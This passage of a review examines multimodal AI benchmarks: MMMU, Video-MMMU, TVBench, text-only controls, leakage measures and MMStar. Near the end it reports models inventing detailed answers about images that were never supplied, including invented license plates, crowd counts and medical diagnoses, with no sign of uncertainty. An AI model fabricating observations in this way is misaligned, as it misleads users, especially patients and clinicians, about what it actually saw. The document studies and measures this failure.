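Zhang and colleagues give the chance level for the group score as 16.67%, which makes most models look worse than random guessing. That figure is right for older models that rate how well each caption fits each video. Such a model produces four ratings, and if they were random, the two correct matches would get the two highest ratings one sixth of the time. A chatbot instead answers four separate two-way questions, so random guessing gets all four right only 6.25% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than that. Each human answer is the most common one among ten people who had passed an entry test, so a typical individual would probably score lower than the reported human scores, though hardly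 as low as 35%.

### Missing frames or misunderstood order

A model can fail these tests because it never received the important frames or because it misunderstood their order. For example, if a model takes 32 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video, the frames are about 19 seconds apart, so an event that lasts three seconds has only a 16% chance of appearing in one. Doshi and Lučić (2026) explain in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* that Google's Gemini models take one frame per second by default. That is enough for most events, but a change visible for a fifth of a second would still fall between two frames 80% of the time.

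For short clips, missing frames explain little of the failure. Limiting people to 32 frames of a clip lowered their text score on Vinoground by two points, to 91.4%, so the frames evidently contained the answer in most cases. GPT-4o scored 54.0% with 32 frames and 49.0% with 64.

*Moment-Video* (2026) compares the two problems directly, using questions about brief events. It tests models after shuffling the frames, which removes only their order, and after deleting the frames that show the key event, which removes the evidence.

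| Model family | Accuracy lost by shuffling | Accuracy lost by deleting the key event |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | 7.9 points | 15.0 points |
| Gemma 4 | 5.2 points | 10.7 points |
| Intern | 2.4 points | 7.7 points |

Each model's accuracy fell more when evidence was missing than when frames were shuffled. The drop from shuffling was still large relative to the models' low starting scores. Qwen 3.6 fell from 27.3% to 19.4%, losing more than a quarter of its correct answers. Shuffling made questions about counting and describing events harder, but not questions about whether an event was visible at all.

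The number of frames sampled matters more as videos get longer. Song and colleagues gave the model more and more frames on 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes. Scores rose by at least five points on 18 of them, and nine were still improving at 600 frames. Where they compared sharper images with denser sampling, sharper images helped clearly more on 11 benchmarks and denser sampling on three. Some apparent failures to follow a video may therefore come from missing a small detail in it.

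Developers now let models choose their own frames. A feature that Google introduced in September 2026 lets a Gemini model search a video, skip most of it and examine a short stretch at a higher frame rate. Doshi and Lučić report that this improves accuracy by up to 7% while using up to 88% fewer tokens. Since the model stays the same, the gain suggests that poor sampling caused some of the earlier errors, although some of it may come from letting the model choose between frames, sound and transcript.

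Models can put pictures in the wrong order even when they have every relevant one, and better sampling can't fix that. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) gives models a set of screenshots from a computer task and asks for their original sequence. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, putting 64.1% of 463 sets in fully correct order. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 59.8% when it was also told the task and used its high reasoning setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash ordered about 79% of the pairs of screenshots correctly, so it probably got many of the failed sets partly right.

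### Learning from a lecture

The tests described so far require little expert knowledge. *Video-MMMU* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can learn something from a video and then use it. The researchers collected 300 college-level lectures in 30 subjects, averaging about eight and a half minutes, and wrote or selected three questions for each.

A perception question asks for information that the lecture shows or states, such as the values in a handwritten note. A comprehension question checks whether the model followed the explanation. For example, if the lecturer calculates how long a projectile flies when launched at 25 degrees, the question may change the angle to 30. An adaptation question requires the model to apply the lesson to a new problem, such as analyzing a different waveform in the same way.

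| Who answered | Perception | Comprehension | Adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior undergraduates | 84.3% | 78.7% | 60.3% | 74.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.0% | 69.7% | 55.7% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 62.0% | 55.7% | 61.2% |
| Random choice | 12.0% | 14.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

The comparison with people was not quite fair. Claude received 20 frames per lecture, about one every 25 seconds, and GPT-4o received 50. The models had no sound in the main test, although some perception questions ask what the lecturer said. Adding a transcript improved perception and comprehension in the two models tested, Claude and the open model Aria, but made adaptation worse.

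A model may also answer an adaptation question correctly without having learned anything from the lecture, since many of these questions come from MMMU and its successor MMMU-Pro and the model may already know how to solve them. Hu and colleagues therefore asked the questions before and after the video and calculated a "knowledge gain", which was 33.1% for people, 15.6% for GPT-4o and 11.4% for Claude. The two models had the same score after the lecture, so Claude must have known more beforehand and learned less.

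### Where models stood in 2026

Scores on both kinds of test have risen a great deal. The 2026 figures in this table come from ByteDance's *Seed2.0* page, which compares the company's models with Google's.

| Test | People | Best model when the test came out | Seed2.0 Lite (April 2026) | Seed2.0 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVBench | 94.8% | 55.5% | 80.4% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 69.6% |
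| Video-MMMU | 74.4% | 65.8% | 88.3% | 86.9% | 87.6% | 88.1% |

On Video-MMMU, all four models score well above the undergraduates. They are within 1.4 points of one another, or about 13 questions, so the test no longer separates them. ByteDance's figures don't include the knowledge gain, so the higher scores may only mean that these models know more about the subjects than the models of 2024 did.

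TVBench still shows clear differences between models, and people remain ahead. After a correction for guessing, Tarsier-34B solved about a third of the questions in 2024, Seed2.0 Lite now solves about 71%, and people solve about 92%. Seed2.0 Lite's uncorrected score rose from 71.5% to 80.4% in a single update between February and April. Such a quick rise suggests that weak temporal understanding stems at least partly from training, but it could also mean that the training included similar questions.

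Results on other tests vary by task. According to ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch*, the Seed2.0 series beats people on EgoTempo, a video benchmark. On *GameplayQA* (2026), a set of questions about video games, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.3% and people scored 80.5%. Models did worst at counting how often something happened (36.5% on average) and ordering events across several videos (38.8%). In *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted what would happen next in 69.6% of cases, compared with 80% for people and 25% for guessing. It scored 30% on a frame retrieval task that requires telling apart similar moments in a sequence, but people scored only 44%, so the task may be too hard to reveal much about models.

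GPT-5's result on *TimeBlind* (2026) is a better sign that newer models do use order when a question requires it. The model scored 46.3% on the benchmark's strictest measure with the frames in order and 3.0% with the frames shuffled.

Some of the strongest models are missing from these comparisons because they don't accept video. *Gemini 3.8 Flash has one major advantage over GPT-6 Astra*, published by Tom's Guide in September 2026, reported that neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 could take video directly. Testers can still give such models a series of frames, as Song and colleagues did with Claude Opus 5 on 840 questions chosen to be hard to answer by shortcuts. It outscored every open model by more than 37 percentage points with the same fixed input, so its advantage can't have come from seeing more of the video. The selection probably widened the gap somewhat, because two open Qwen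 models had helped remove questions they could already answer. Letting the strongest systems use tools added about 20 points more.

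## College exam questions and expert knowledge: MMMU

Most questions in MME, MMBench and SEED-Bench need only everyday knowledge, so they are a weak test of expert knowledge. Yue and colleagues designed MMMU to test whether a model can combine what an image shows with university-level knowledge of the subject.

### Choosing the questions

The team started from a list of common university majors and kept those in which pictures regularly convey information. They left out law and linguistics because they could not find enough suitable questions. The 30 remaining subjects belong to six disciplines: art and design, business, science, health and medicine, humanities and social science, and technology and engineering. The questions use 30 types of image, including photographs, paintings, charts, maps, sheet music, chemical structures and medical scans.

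More than 50 students, including some of the paper's coauthors, collected about 13,000 questions in their own fields and wrote new ones where necessary. To limit contamination, the team advised them to choose questions whose answers were printed separately, for instance at the end of the textbook. This makes a question and its answer less likely to appear together in a model's training data, but both could still be there.

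The team then removed duplicates and sorted the questions by difficulty, dropping the roughly 10% that seemed very easy. Of the 11,550 that remained, 28% count as easy, 45% as medium and 27% as hard.

### One question, step by step

One medical question shows a front view of the human heart, with the four chambers marked P, Q, R and S. It asks in which order a blood cell returning from the body passes through them. The options are R-S-P-Q, Q-S-R-P, P-R-Q-S and S-R-P-Q. To answer it, a model needs three things:

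- *Perception:* it has to work out which part of the drawing each letter marks.
- *Knowledge:* it has to know that blood from the body enters the right atrium, moves to the right ventricle, and comes back from the lungs through the left atrium to the left ventricle. It also has to know that the right side of the heart is on the left in a front view.
- *Reasoning:* it has to put the letters in that order. P is the right atrium, R the right ventricle, Q the left atrium and S the left ventricle, so the answer is P-R-Q-S.

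GPT-4V listed the four chambers in the correct order but chose S-R-P-Q. Yue and colleagues count this as a perception error because the model had the facts right but matched the letters to the wrong chambers. Confusing only left and right would have given Q-S-P-R, which is not among the options. Its answer puts three of the four letters on the wrong chamber, which looks more like a failure to read the diagram than a gap in anatomical knowledge.

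### What "expert" means

For a human baseline, Yue and colleagues recruited 90 college seniors, three per subject. Each student answered the 30 validation questions in their own subject and could consult textbooks but not search the internet. The worst result was 76.2%, the middle 82.6% and the best 88.6%.

No student took the whole test, and the three human scores appear to combine the lowest, middle and highest scores in each subject. If so, chance could explain most of the spread. If all 90 students had an 82.6% chance of answering each question correctly, then with only 30 questions each, the lowest of three scores would average about 77% and the highest about 88%. The true effect of chance is somewhat smaller, because some questions are hard for everyone. The middle score is therefore the most useful for comparison, and the highest, 88.6%, is not a good estimate of what an outstanding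 student would score.

An "expert" here is someone close to finishing a first degree who can consult the textbook, so the baseline does not show how a radiologist or a practising engineer would do. Yue and colleagues relate their test to a proposed definition of "Expert AGI", a system that performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a broad range of tasks. They regard a high MMMU score as necessary for such a system but not sufficient, because an exam score does not translate into a percentile of skilled adults, and because experts do much besides exams.

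### The first results

GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the test questions in 2023. The leading open models of the time, such as BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, reached about 34%, ten points above random choice. On the validation questions, Google reported 59.4% for Gemini Ultra, 2.6 points above GPT-4V's 56.8%. Comparing Gemini Ultra's validation score with GPT-4V's test score would overstate that lead at almost four points.

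| Discipline | Random choice | LLaVA-1.5-13B | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social science | 22.8% | 54.7% | 76.3% |
| Art and design | 24.1% | 49.8% | 65.3% |
| Business | 24.9% | 28.2% | 64.3% |
| Health and medicine | 25.3% | 34.9% | 63.5% |
| Science | 21.6% | 25.9% | 48.4% |
| Technology and engineering | 24.8% | 28.3% | 41.7% |

LLaVA-1.5 did only slightly better than guessing in science, business and engineering. Yue and colleagues suggest that art and the humanities are easier because their images are more natural and their questions need less reasoning. On the validation questions, the middle student score was only 5 points lower in technology and engineering (79.1%) than in art and design (84.2%), while GPT-4V's score was 29 points lower (36.7% compared with 65.8%).

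Scores varied with the type of image as well as the discipline. MMMU groups music with art and design, but GPT-4V scored only 38.6% on music, compared with 80.5% on design. All the models did badly on sheet music, chemical structures and geometric shapes, and some scored close to chance. Yue and colleagues note that photographs and paintings are more common in training data. The harder images may also require more precise reading, because moving a note up by one line changes its pitch, while a small shift in a painting rarely changes what it depicts.

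GPT-4V's advantage also depended on difficulty. It beat BLIP-2 by 35 points on the easy questions (76.1% against 41.0%) but by less than 3 on the hard ones (31.2% against 28.5%).

### Why GPT-4V failed

Experts examined 150 randomly chosen GPT-4V errors, using the model's written explanations and, where available, the reference solutions. They attributed 35% to perception, 29% to a lack of knowledge and 26% to reasoning. The rest included misread question text (6%), refusals (3%) and faulty answer keys (2%).

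If the sample is representative, GPT-4V answered about 16% of all test questions wrong because of perception errors, 13% because of missing knowledge and 12% because of reasoning errors. The order of the first two is uncertain, because they differ by only about nine errors in the sample.

GPT-4V's answer to an optics question is a clear example of a perception error. A beam of light enters a lens parallel to the lens's axis, and five arrows show directions it might leave in. GPT-4V correctly explained that the lens bends the beam towards the focal point, but it chose arrow C instead of arrow E, which leads to the focal point.

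The example of missing knowledge concerns a 38-year-old man with palpitations and a heart murmur. The image is a table of oxygen levels and pressures in different parts of his heart, and the model has to identify which valve is defective and how. GPT-4V copied the numbers correctly but lacked the knowledge to tell which were normal. Oxygen saturation rises from 75% on the right side of the heart to 99% on the left, which is normal because the blood passes through the lungs in between. GPT-4V misread the rise as a sign that blood was leaking between the two sides. The abnormal value was the resting pressure in the left ventricle, which was 45 instead of the normal 5 to 12 because blood was flowing back from the aorta. The aortic valve was therefore the one leaking, but GPT-4V chose the mitral valve.

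In the reasoning example, the task is to find the radius and height that minimize the material needed for a cone-shaped cup holding 36π cubic inches. GPT-4V wrote down the right formulas, described the calculus as complex, and tried the four options instead. It rejected option B, which has the right volume, accepted option D, which doesn't, and stopped without comparing the surface areas. Option A is correct because it needs about 98 square inches of material, compared with about 107 for option B.

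### One error, several possible causes

Many cases are harder to classify. In the heart-pressure case, GPT-4V gave the normal pressure in the left atrium as 10, which was the patient's value, but still concluded that blood was leaking back into that chamber. Such a leak would usually raise the pressure there, so the answer also involved a reasoning error.

Another question highlights part of an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and asks for that part's name. The correct answer was the P wave, which comes from the atria, but GPT-4V answered the QRS complex, the taller spike produced by the ventricles. Its answer included no reasons, and Yue and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may have used only the highlighted part, whose pointed shape resembles a QRS complex, or it may have processed the whole trace and failed to recognise a P wave. They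 labelled the mistake as both a perception error and a lack of knowledge.

Yue and colleagues give two labels to five of the 50 errors they describe in detail, including the one on the "accept state" diagram from computer science. They also count an error under knowledge if the model misread the image because it lacked specialist knowledge. Counting those errors under perception instead would give perception a larger share.

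Their perception category also includes object hallucination. When asked what a caption for a picture of a castle could mention, GPT-4V chose "a moat and crenellations", although the picture does not show whether there is a moat. The question mentions water-filled moats, which may have prompted the mistake.

People with relevant training often disagree about such labels. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), seven medically qualified annotators classified errors in models' answers about 20 clinical cases. Their agreement on the type of error averaged 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement is harder with the eleven types they used than with three, but the figure is still low.

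The method of sorting errors also matters. *SciVideoBench* (2025), a test on scientific videos, traced errors by two older Gemini models to wrong perception in 70.68% of cases, faulty reasoning in 63.25% and missing knowledge in 49.40%, an average of about 1.8 causes per error. *More Thought, Less Accuracy* (2025) used GPT-5 to sort errors and found more than one cause in fewer than 4% of them. The models and tasks were different, but such a wide gap suggests that the two methods also differ in when they record a second cause.

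A model's explanation can mislead people who classify its errors. In an example from Gu (2025), GPT-5 guessed the correct answer to a medical question without the image, then justified it with faulty reasoning. Explanations may also misrepresent how a model reached a wrong answer, so the percentages in an error analysis are best read as rough proportions.

### From 57% to 85%

Scores on the original MMMU rose by almost 30 points in a little over two years. The first two figures in this table come from Yue and colleagues, who added newer models to their results, and the others come from AI Stats, a website that collects published scores.

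| Date | Model | MMMU score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4V | 56.8% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 69.1% |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 84.2% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 85.4% |
| February 2026 | Seed 2.0 Pro | 85.4% |

Most of the rise in model scores came before mid-2025. The best models now score between the middle student score of 82.6% and the best student score of 88.6%.

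MMMU scores from different testers are not interchangeable. Vals AI, which ran its own tests and has since archived the benchmark, lists 62.16% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, seven points below the figure in the table. It also lists 22.77% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, which is no better than guessing. Qwen 3.5 models with 27 and 397 billion parameters have published scores of 82.3% and 85%, so a technical fault is much more likely to have caused the low score than a lack of ability.

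GPT-4V would have scored about 71% on the test questions without its perception errors, 69% without its knowledge errors, or 67% without its reasoning errors. The rise to 85% therefore required progress on at least two of these three kinds of error, unless models memorised many of the answers.

Longer reasoning before answering is one likely cause. GPT-5 scored 84.2% with its "thinking" mode on, and a model that works through a problem at length is less likely to stop halfway, as GPT-4V did with the cone.

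Better language models probably also contributed, as they did to LLaVA's scores on MMBench. Size alone explains less, since the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model comes within three points of one almost 15 times as large. Contamination may also explain some of the rise, because the questions have been public since 2023.

### What newer models get wrong

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark by selecting questions from 18 existing benchmarks, including MMMU and its harder successor, MMMU-Pro. They removed questions that models could often answer without the image, that nearly all models got right, or that had faulty answers or unclear wording. Only 15.7% of the MMMU questions remained.

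Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 27 models tested, scored 75.4% on visual perception, 70.2% on expert knowledge and 40.4% on visual logic. The low logic score suggests that reasoning about images is now a greater weakness than perception or knowledge. But the logic questions may be harder than the others, and a score does not show why a model failed.

*MMR-Life* (2026), a test with everyday images, sorted 140 errors by GPT-5 and 140 by Gemini 2.5 Pro by cause. Reasoning errors were the most common. "Abstraction errors", such as failing to make an association, were a separate category.

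| Source | Models | Material | Perception | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | GPT-4V | College questions | 35% | 29% | 26% |
| *MMR-Life* | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Everyday images | 12% | 17% | 32%, plus 17% abstraction |

Part of this shift towards reasoning comes from the choice of questions. *MMR-Life* tests reasoning by design, and it analyzed 20 errors from each type of reasoning, regardless of how common errors were in that type.

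Results differ for technical drawings. *DynaSolidGeo* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen3-VL model on solid geometry, and visual perception was the largest source of errors, ahead of logical reasoning. In *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (2025), perception accounted for 43% of 36 errors by three models on an earth science exam for school leavers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three, made six errors, four of them perceptual.

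Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly perceptual errors on geometry and earth science diagrams, but perception was the smallest of the main error categories when it and GPT-5 answered questions about everyday images. The content of the images seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), whose tests include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, provides the closest evidence for college courses. It reports many perception errors on course questions with images and attributes them to the large number of abstract sketches. Engineering questions often use such sketches, so perception is probably still a major problem there, although none of these analyses reports engineering separately.

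More reasoning may not solve that problem. A model that misreads a circuit diagram at the start can reason carefully from the wrong circuit. *More Thought, Less Accuracy* also found that longer reasoning tends to cause "visual forgetting", in which the model uses the image less as its text gets longer. This also appears to happen in long image descriptions.

Models still differ in how much they know, although missing knowledge is not the largest category in any of these newer analyses. On MMGist's expert questions, which come from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, commercial models averaged 55.2% and the larger open models 38.7%, a gap of 16.5 points. The gap was 8.7 points on visual perception and 2.9 on spatial understanding. Expert questions also require reasoning, so missing facts don't account for the entire 16.5-point gap. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on these questions is a poor guide to the performance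 of an open model that a hospital or laboratory might run.

### Medical answers with and without images

The strongest claim that reasoning now matters more than knowledge comes from medicine. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures in reasoning about causes or time, rather than to gaps in knowledge. General-purpose models also gave hallucination-free answers more often than models trained specifically for medicine (a median of 76.6% against 51.3%). This suggests that adding medical facts is not enough to prevent hallucinations, although the two groups of models differed in other ways.

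This result provides little evidence about how models interpret images, because the study tested medical reasoning and the retrieval of biomedical information mainly from text. Its clinical case reports contained images, but the team used GPT-4o to summarise the images in words. A model working from such a summary cannot misread the scan itself, so the study could not measure how often misreading leads to a wrong diagnosis. The study also defined hallucination broadly, as any output that is factually wrong, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could affect a clinical decision.

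Tests that do require models to read medical images leave more room for improvement than MMMU does. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.0% on MMGist's medical questions, compared with 70.2% on its expert questions. *Medical thinking with multiple images* introduces a benchmark with an average of 6.68 images per case. The model has to interpret each image and combine the findings into a diagnosis. On the benchmark's 720 test cases, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored between 54.9% and 57.2%. The benchmark also evaluates the intermediate steps, so it can distinguish a misread scan from a wrong conclusion.

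## Right answers without the image

An MMMU score is weak evidence that a model can read images if the model could have answered the questions without them. To check this, researchers withhold the images, ask the same questions with the same options, and compare the text-only score with chance. If every question needed its image, the text-only score would be about equal to chance.

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, ran this control on six test suites. These are their results for GPT-4V, with the average difference that the images made to 16 models:

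| Test | Guessing | GPT-4V without images | GPT-4V with images | Points gained from the images, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (validation) | 22.1% | 45.1% | 53.6% | 5.8 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 24.2% | 68.2% | 81.4% | 10.0 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 23.8% | 62.5% | 75.3% | 10.3 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 17.9% | 25.4% | 44.7% | 10.8 |
| SEED-Bench (image questions) | 24.3% | 28.4% | 71.6% | 33.7 |
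| MMBench (public questions) | 0.0% | 17.6% | 69.6% | 50.1 |

MMMU has the worst problem with questions that models can answer without the image. The language model Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on it without the images, close to the 44.4% its multimodal version scored with them.

A low text-only score is harder to interpret, because some models decline to answer when they have no image. GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.1% on the SEED-Bench image questions without the images, far below chance. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, which encourage a model to answer and show it the expected format, raised the score to 26.8%.

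### Why a model can be right

Sometimes the question gives the answer away. One item that Chen and colleagues found asks "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?"

Other questions can be answered from general knowledge alone, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?" One suggested fix is to ask for the capital of the highlighted area instead, so that a model first has to identify the state in the picture.

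The third possibility is contamination, which is hard to prove from outside because companies rarely publish their training data. Chen and colleagues cite as evidence a question that depends on its image but that 16 of 22 language models answered correctly without it. The models may have memorised it. They may also all tend to pick the most plausible option, and anyone searching thousands of questions will find some where that option happens to be right.

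To estimate how many questions can be answered without the image, the team counted those that at least six of eight large language models answered correctly from the text alone. These made up 57.2% of ScienceQA and 46.2% of AI2D. If the models had guessed independently among four options, six or more would have been right on only 0.4% of questions, so luck explains almost none of these results. But the count does not distinguish between questions the models answered using general knowledge and questions they had seen in training.

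A model can also learn patterns in how a benchmark's questions and answers are written. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On unseen test questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original language model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. The trained model must have learned which answers tend to go with which wording. The leading models may not have used the same patterns, but a high score on this benchmark doesn't require the ability to read an X-ray.

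### Filters and how they age

Researchers building the 2023 suites knew about the problem. For SEED-Bench, Li and colleagues gave the generated questions to three language models without the images and removed the 5.52% that all three answered correctly. This rule was lenient, since it kept questions that only two of the three answered correctly. Some of the removals were probably due to luck, because three models guessing independently would all be right on 1.6% of four-option questions.

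The filter seemed to work at the time, since text-only models scored just above chance on the finished benchmark. But these models were small, and they included the Vicuna and LLaMA models that had done the filtering. When Chen and colleagues gave the image questions to Qwen1.5-72B, a much larger language model, it scored 40.7% with two worked examples in the prompt. A model would get that score if it knew 22% of the answers and guessed the rest. A filter removes only the questions that its models can answer without the image, so a later model with more knowledge or better reasoning will be able to answer some of those that remain.

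Liu and colleagues screened MMBench by giving stronger models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, the questions without the images. When more than half of the models answered a question correctly, a person checked it and removed it if it was unsuitable. After this screening, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.9% without images under CircularEval, which requires the right answer in every option order. It scored highest on reasoning about relations, at 7.4%.

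This 2.9% probably understates how much a model can guess. GPT-4 had helped choose which questions to remove, and GPT-4 Turbo's SEED-Bench result suggests that it declines many questions when the picture is missing. In March 2024, a month before the revised MMBench came out, Chen and colleagues measured a text-only score of 26.2% for InternLM-XComposer2 on the public questions. The revision may have removed some of the questions that InternLM-XComposer2 answered correctly, but that model was also less likely to decline questions.

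### Gain and leakage

Chen and colleagues define two measures to separate what a model gets from the image from what it may have memorised:

multimodal gain = score with images − score without images

multimodal leakage = max(0, score without images − score of the underlying language model)

The second formula compares the multimodal model, deprived of its images, with the language model its developers started from. Neither receives a picture, so any improvement must come from the multimodal training. GPT-4V and the open model Sphinx-X-MoE differ sharply on MMMU:

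| | GPT-4V | Sphinx-X-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| With images | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Without images | 45.1% | 43.6% |
| Underlying language model | 41.2% | 25.7% |
| Gain | 8.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Leakage | 3.9 points | 17.9 points |

Without images, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 17.9 points higher than the language model it was built on, and adding images raised its score by only another 1.2 points. Chen and colleagues interpret the 17.9-point gain as a sign that test questions had leaked into the multimodal training data.

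The paper's own results suggest a more ordinary explanation for much of this leakage. The underlying language model, Mixtral, scored 25.7% on MMMU when it received the questions alone but 35.1% with two worked examples. Using the higher score as the baseline reduces the leakage to 8.5 points. On the SEED-Bench image questions, the same change of baseline reduces it from 26.4 points to 4.1. Mixtral evidently had more relevant knowledge than its first scores suggested but often failed to give a usable answer, and multimodal training fixed that. The remaining 8.5 points on MMMU could be contamination, or facts that the model learned during multimodal training.

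The measure can also miss contamination. If the language model had already memorised a test question, it gets that question right both before and after multimodal training, so the difference is zero.

Gain is more reliable, but it can't be compared between suites. MMBench has the highest average gain partly because CircularEval lowers text-only scores towards zero, which leaves more room for improvement. Gain also doesn't count cases where a model reads the image correctly but already knew the answer.

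### MMStar

Chen and colleagues then built a benchmark, MMStar, from questions that should require their images. They gave eight large language models 22,401 questions from the six suites without the images. They kept a question only if at most two of the eight models got it right, which left 11,607. Three experts then chose 1,500 of these, 250 for each of six abilities, after checking that each answer depended on the image.

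The automatic step is much stricter than SEED-Bench's, but it also discards many good questions. If all eight models guessed independently among four options, three or more would be right about 32% of the time, so it would discard nearly a third of the questions that need an image. That loss is reasonable for a benchmark of only 1,500 questions.

Without images, 22 language models scored between 7.2% and 26.4% on MMStar, where random choice gets 24.6%. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the questions need their images. Eight of the models had been used to filter the questions, and no more than two of them had correctly answered any question that remained, so their average was bound to be low. The other 14 are a fairer test, and none of them did much better than chance. But the largest of these has 13 billion parameters, so the result does not show how a stronger model that wasn't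 used for filtering would score.

Results with images are better evidence. GPT-4V scored 46.1% when it processed the images at low resolution and 57.1% at high resolution. The questions were worded the same both times, so the extra 11 points must come from the images.

The MMStar results also show the weakness of the leakage measure. Monkey-Chat, an open model, had the highest leakage, 17.6 points, but it scored 24.8% without images, no better than guessing. Its leakage was high only because its underlying language model had scored 7.2%.

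### Descriptions of images that do not exist

In these experiments, a model usually only has to pick an option, but Asadi and colleagues looked at what leading models write when the image is missing. They wrote 200 open questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", in 20 categories. They sent these to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 through the developers' APIs, with no image or further instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty.

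On average, every model answered more than 60% of the questions without doing either. The team calls such an answer a mirage. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The rate depended heavily on the setting. An instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised it to between 90% and 100% for most models. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps, except when the message included a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". Software that connects models can produce this situation when an upload fails, though the line is false and a person who trusted it might also assume there was a picture.

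Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, without supplying any images. The model's invented findings were more often diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, than normal results. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked for a "final diagnosis" and claimed that there was an attachment.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that mirages occur because training data contain no examples with a missing or mismatched image. Nothing in training therefore discourages the model from answering in that case, and it fills in the most likely picture for the question. That picture contains a notable finding because people mostly ask about an image when it shows something of interest.

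Models also answer too readily when they have an image but it lacks the necessary information. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored models on whether they declined such questions and gave a good reason. On open questions that needed missing background knowledge, such as where or when something happened, Gemma 4 26B scored 80.0 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.3. The last two also did unusually badly on answerable open questions, so a problem with the test set-up may have lowered their scores.

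### Newer models on newer tests

Asadi and colleagues also ran the text-only control on existing benchmarks. The table shows three of them: a four-option version of MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already filtered out questions text-only models could solve; MedXpertQA-MM, on medicine; and MicroVQA, on microscopy. The text-only percentages are calculated from the number of correct answers Asadi and colleagues report.

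| Model | MMMU-Pro, without → with images | MedXpertQA-MM, without → with images | MicroVQA, without → with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% → 76.0% | 43.9% → 65.5% | 43.8% → 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% → 68.0% | 49.2% → 65.9% | 44.9% → 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% → 81.0% | 37.9% → 77.8% | 32.1% → 68.8% |
| Chance level | 25% | 20% | 20% |

One study reports that four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks without the images. This "mirage score" is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, and it does not subtract chance. That matters most for VQA-RAD, a radiology test with only yes/no questions. A model that scored 70% there with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 71%.

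They also state that a model's score without images was always larger than its gain from adding them. In the table, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on the medical and microscopy tests. Once chance is subtracted from the score without images, the model gained more from the images than it scored without them on all three tests, including MMMU-Pro, where it was 19.6 points above chance without images and gained another 36.4 with them.

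Newer models therefore seem to use images much more than GPT-4V did. Without the images, GPT-4V fell 54.9 points short of a perfect score on MMMU. With them, it recovered 8.5 of those points, or 15%. Gemini 3 Pro recovered 36.4 of 55.4 points, or 66%, on MMMU-Pro. The tests differ, but MMMU-Pro is harder.

GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with this prompt in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. Asadi and colleagues think that a model answering as if it had the image draws on patterns it does not use when told to guess. The prompt also asked for a written reason, which may have affected the answers. Either way, a filter that asks models to guess will miss some questions that they can answer without the image.

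Gemini 3 Pro's text-only score also rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests the model had learned something about that benchmark in training. The standard prompts in these tests included the name, which may have raised the text-only scores reported above.

To compare models fairly, the team removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image. Only 25% of MMMU-Pro, 26% of MedXpertQA-MM and 23% of MicroVQA remained. At least one of three independent guessers would be right on 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option ones, so the removals do not mean that three quarters of the questions were faulty.

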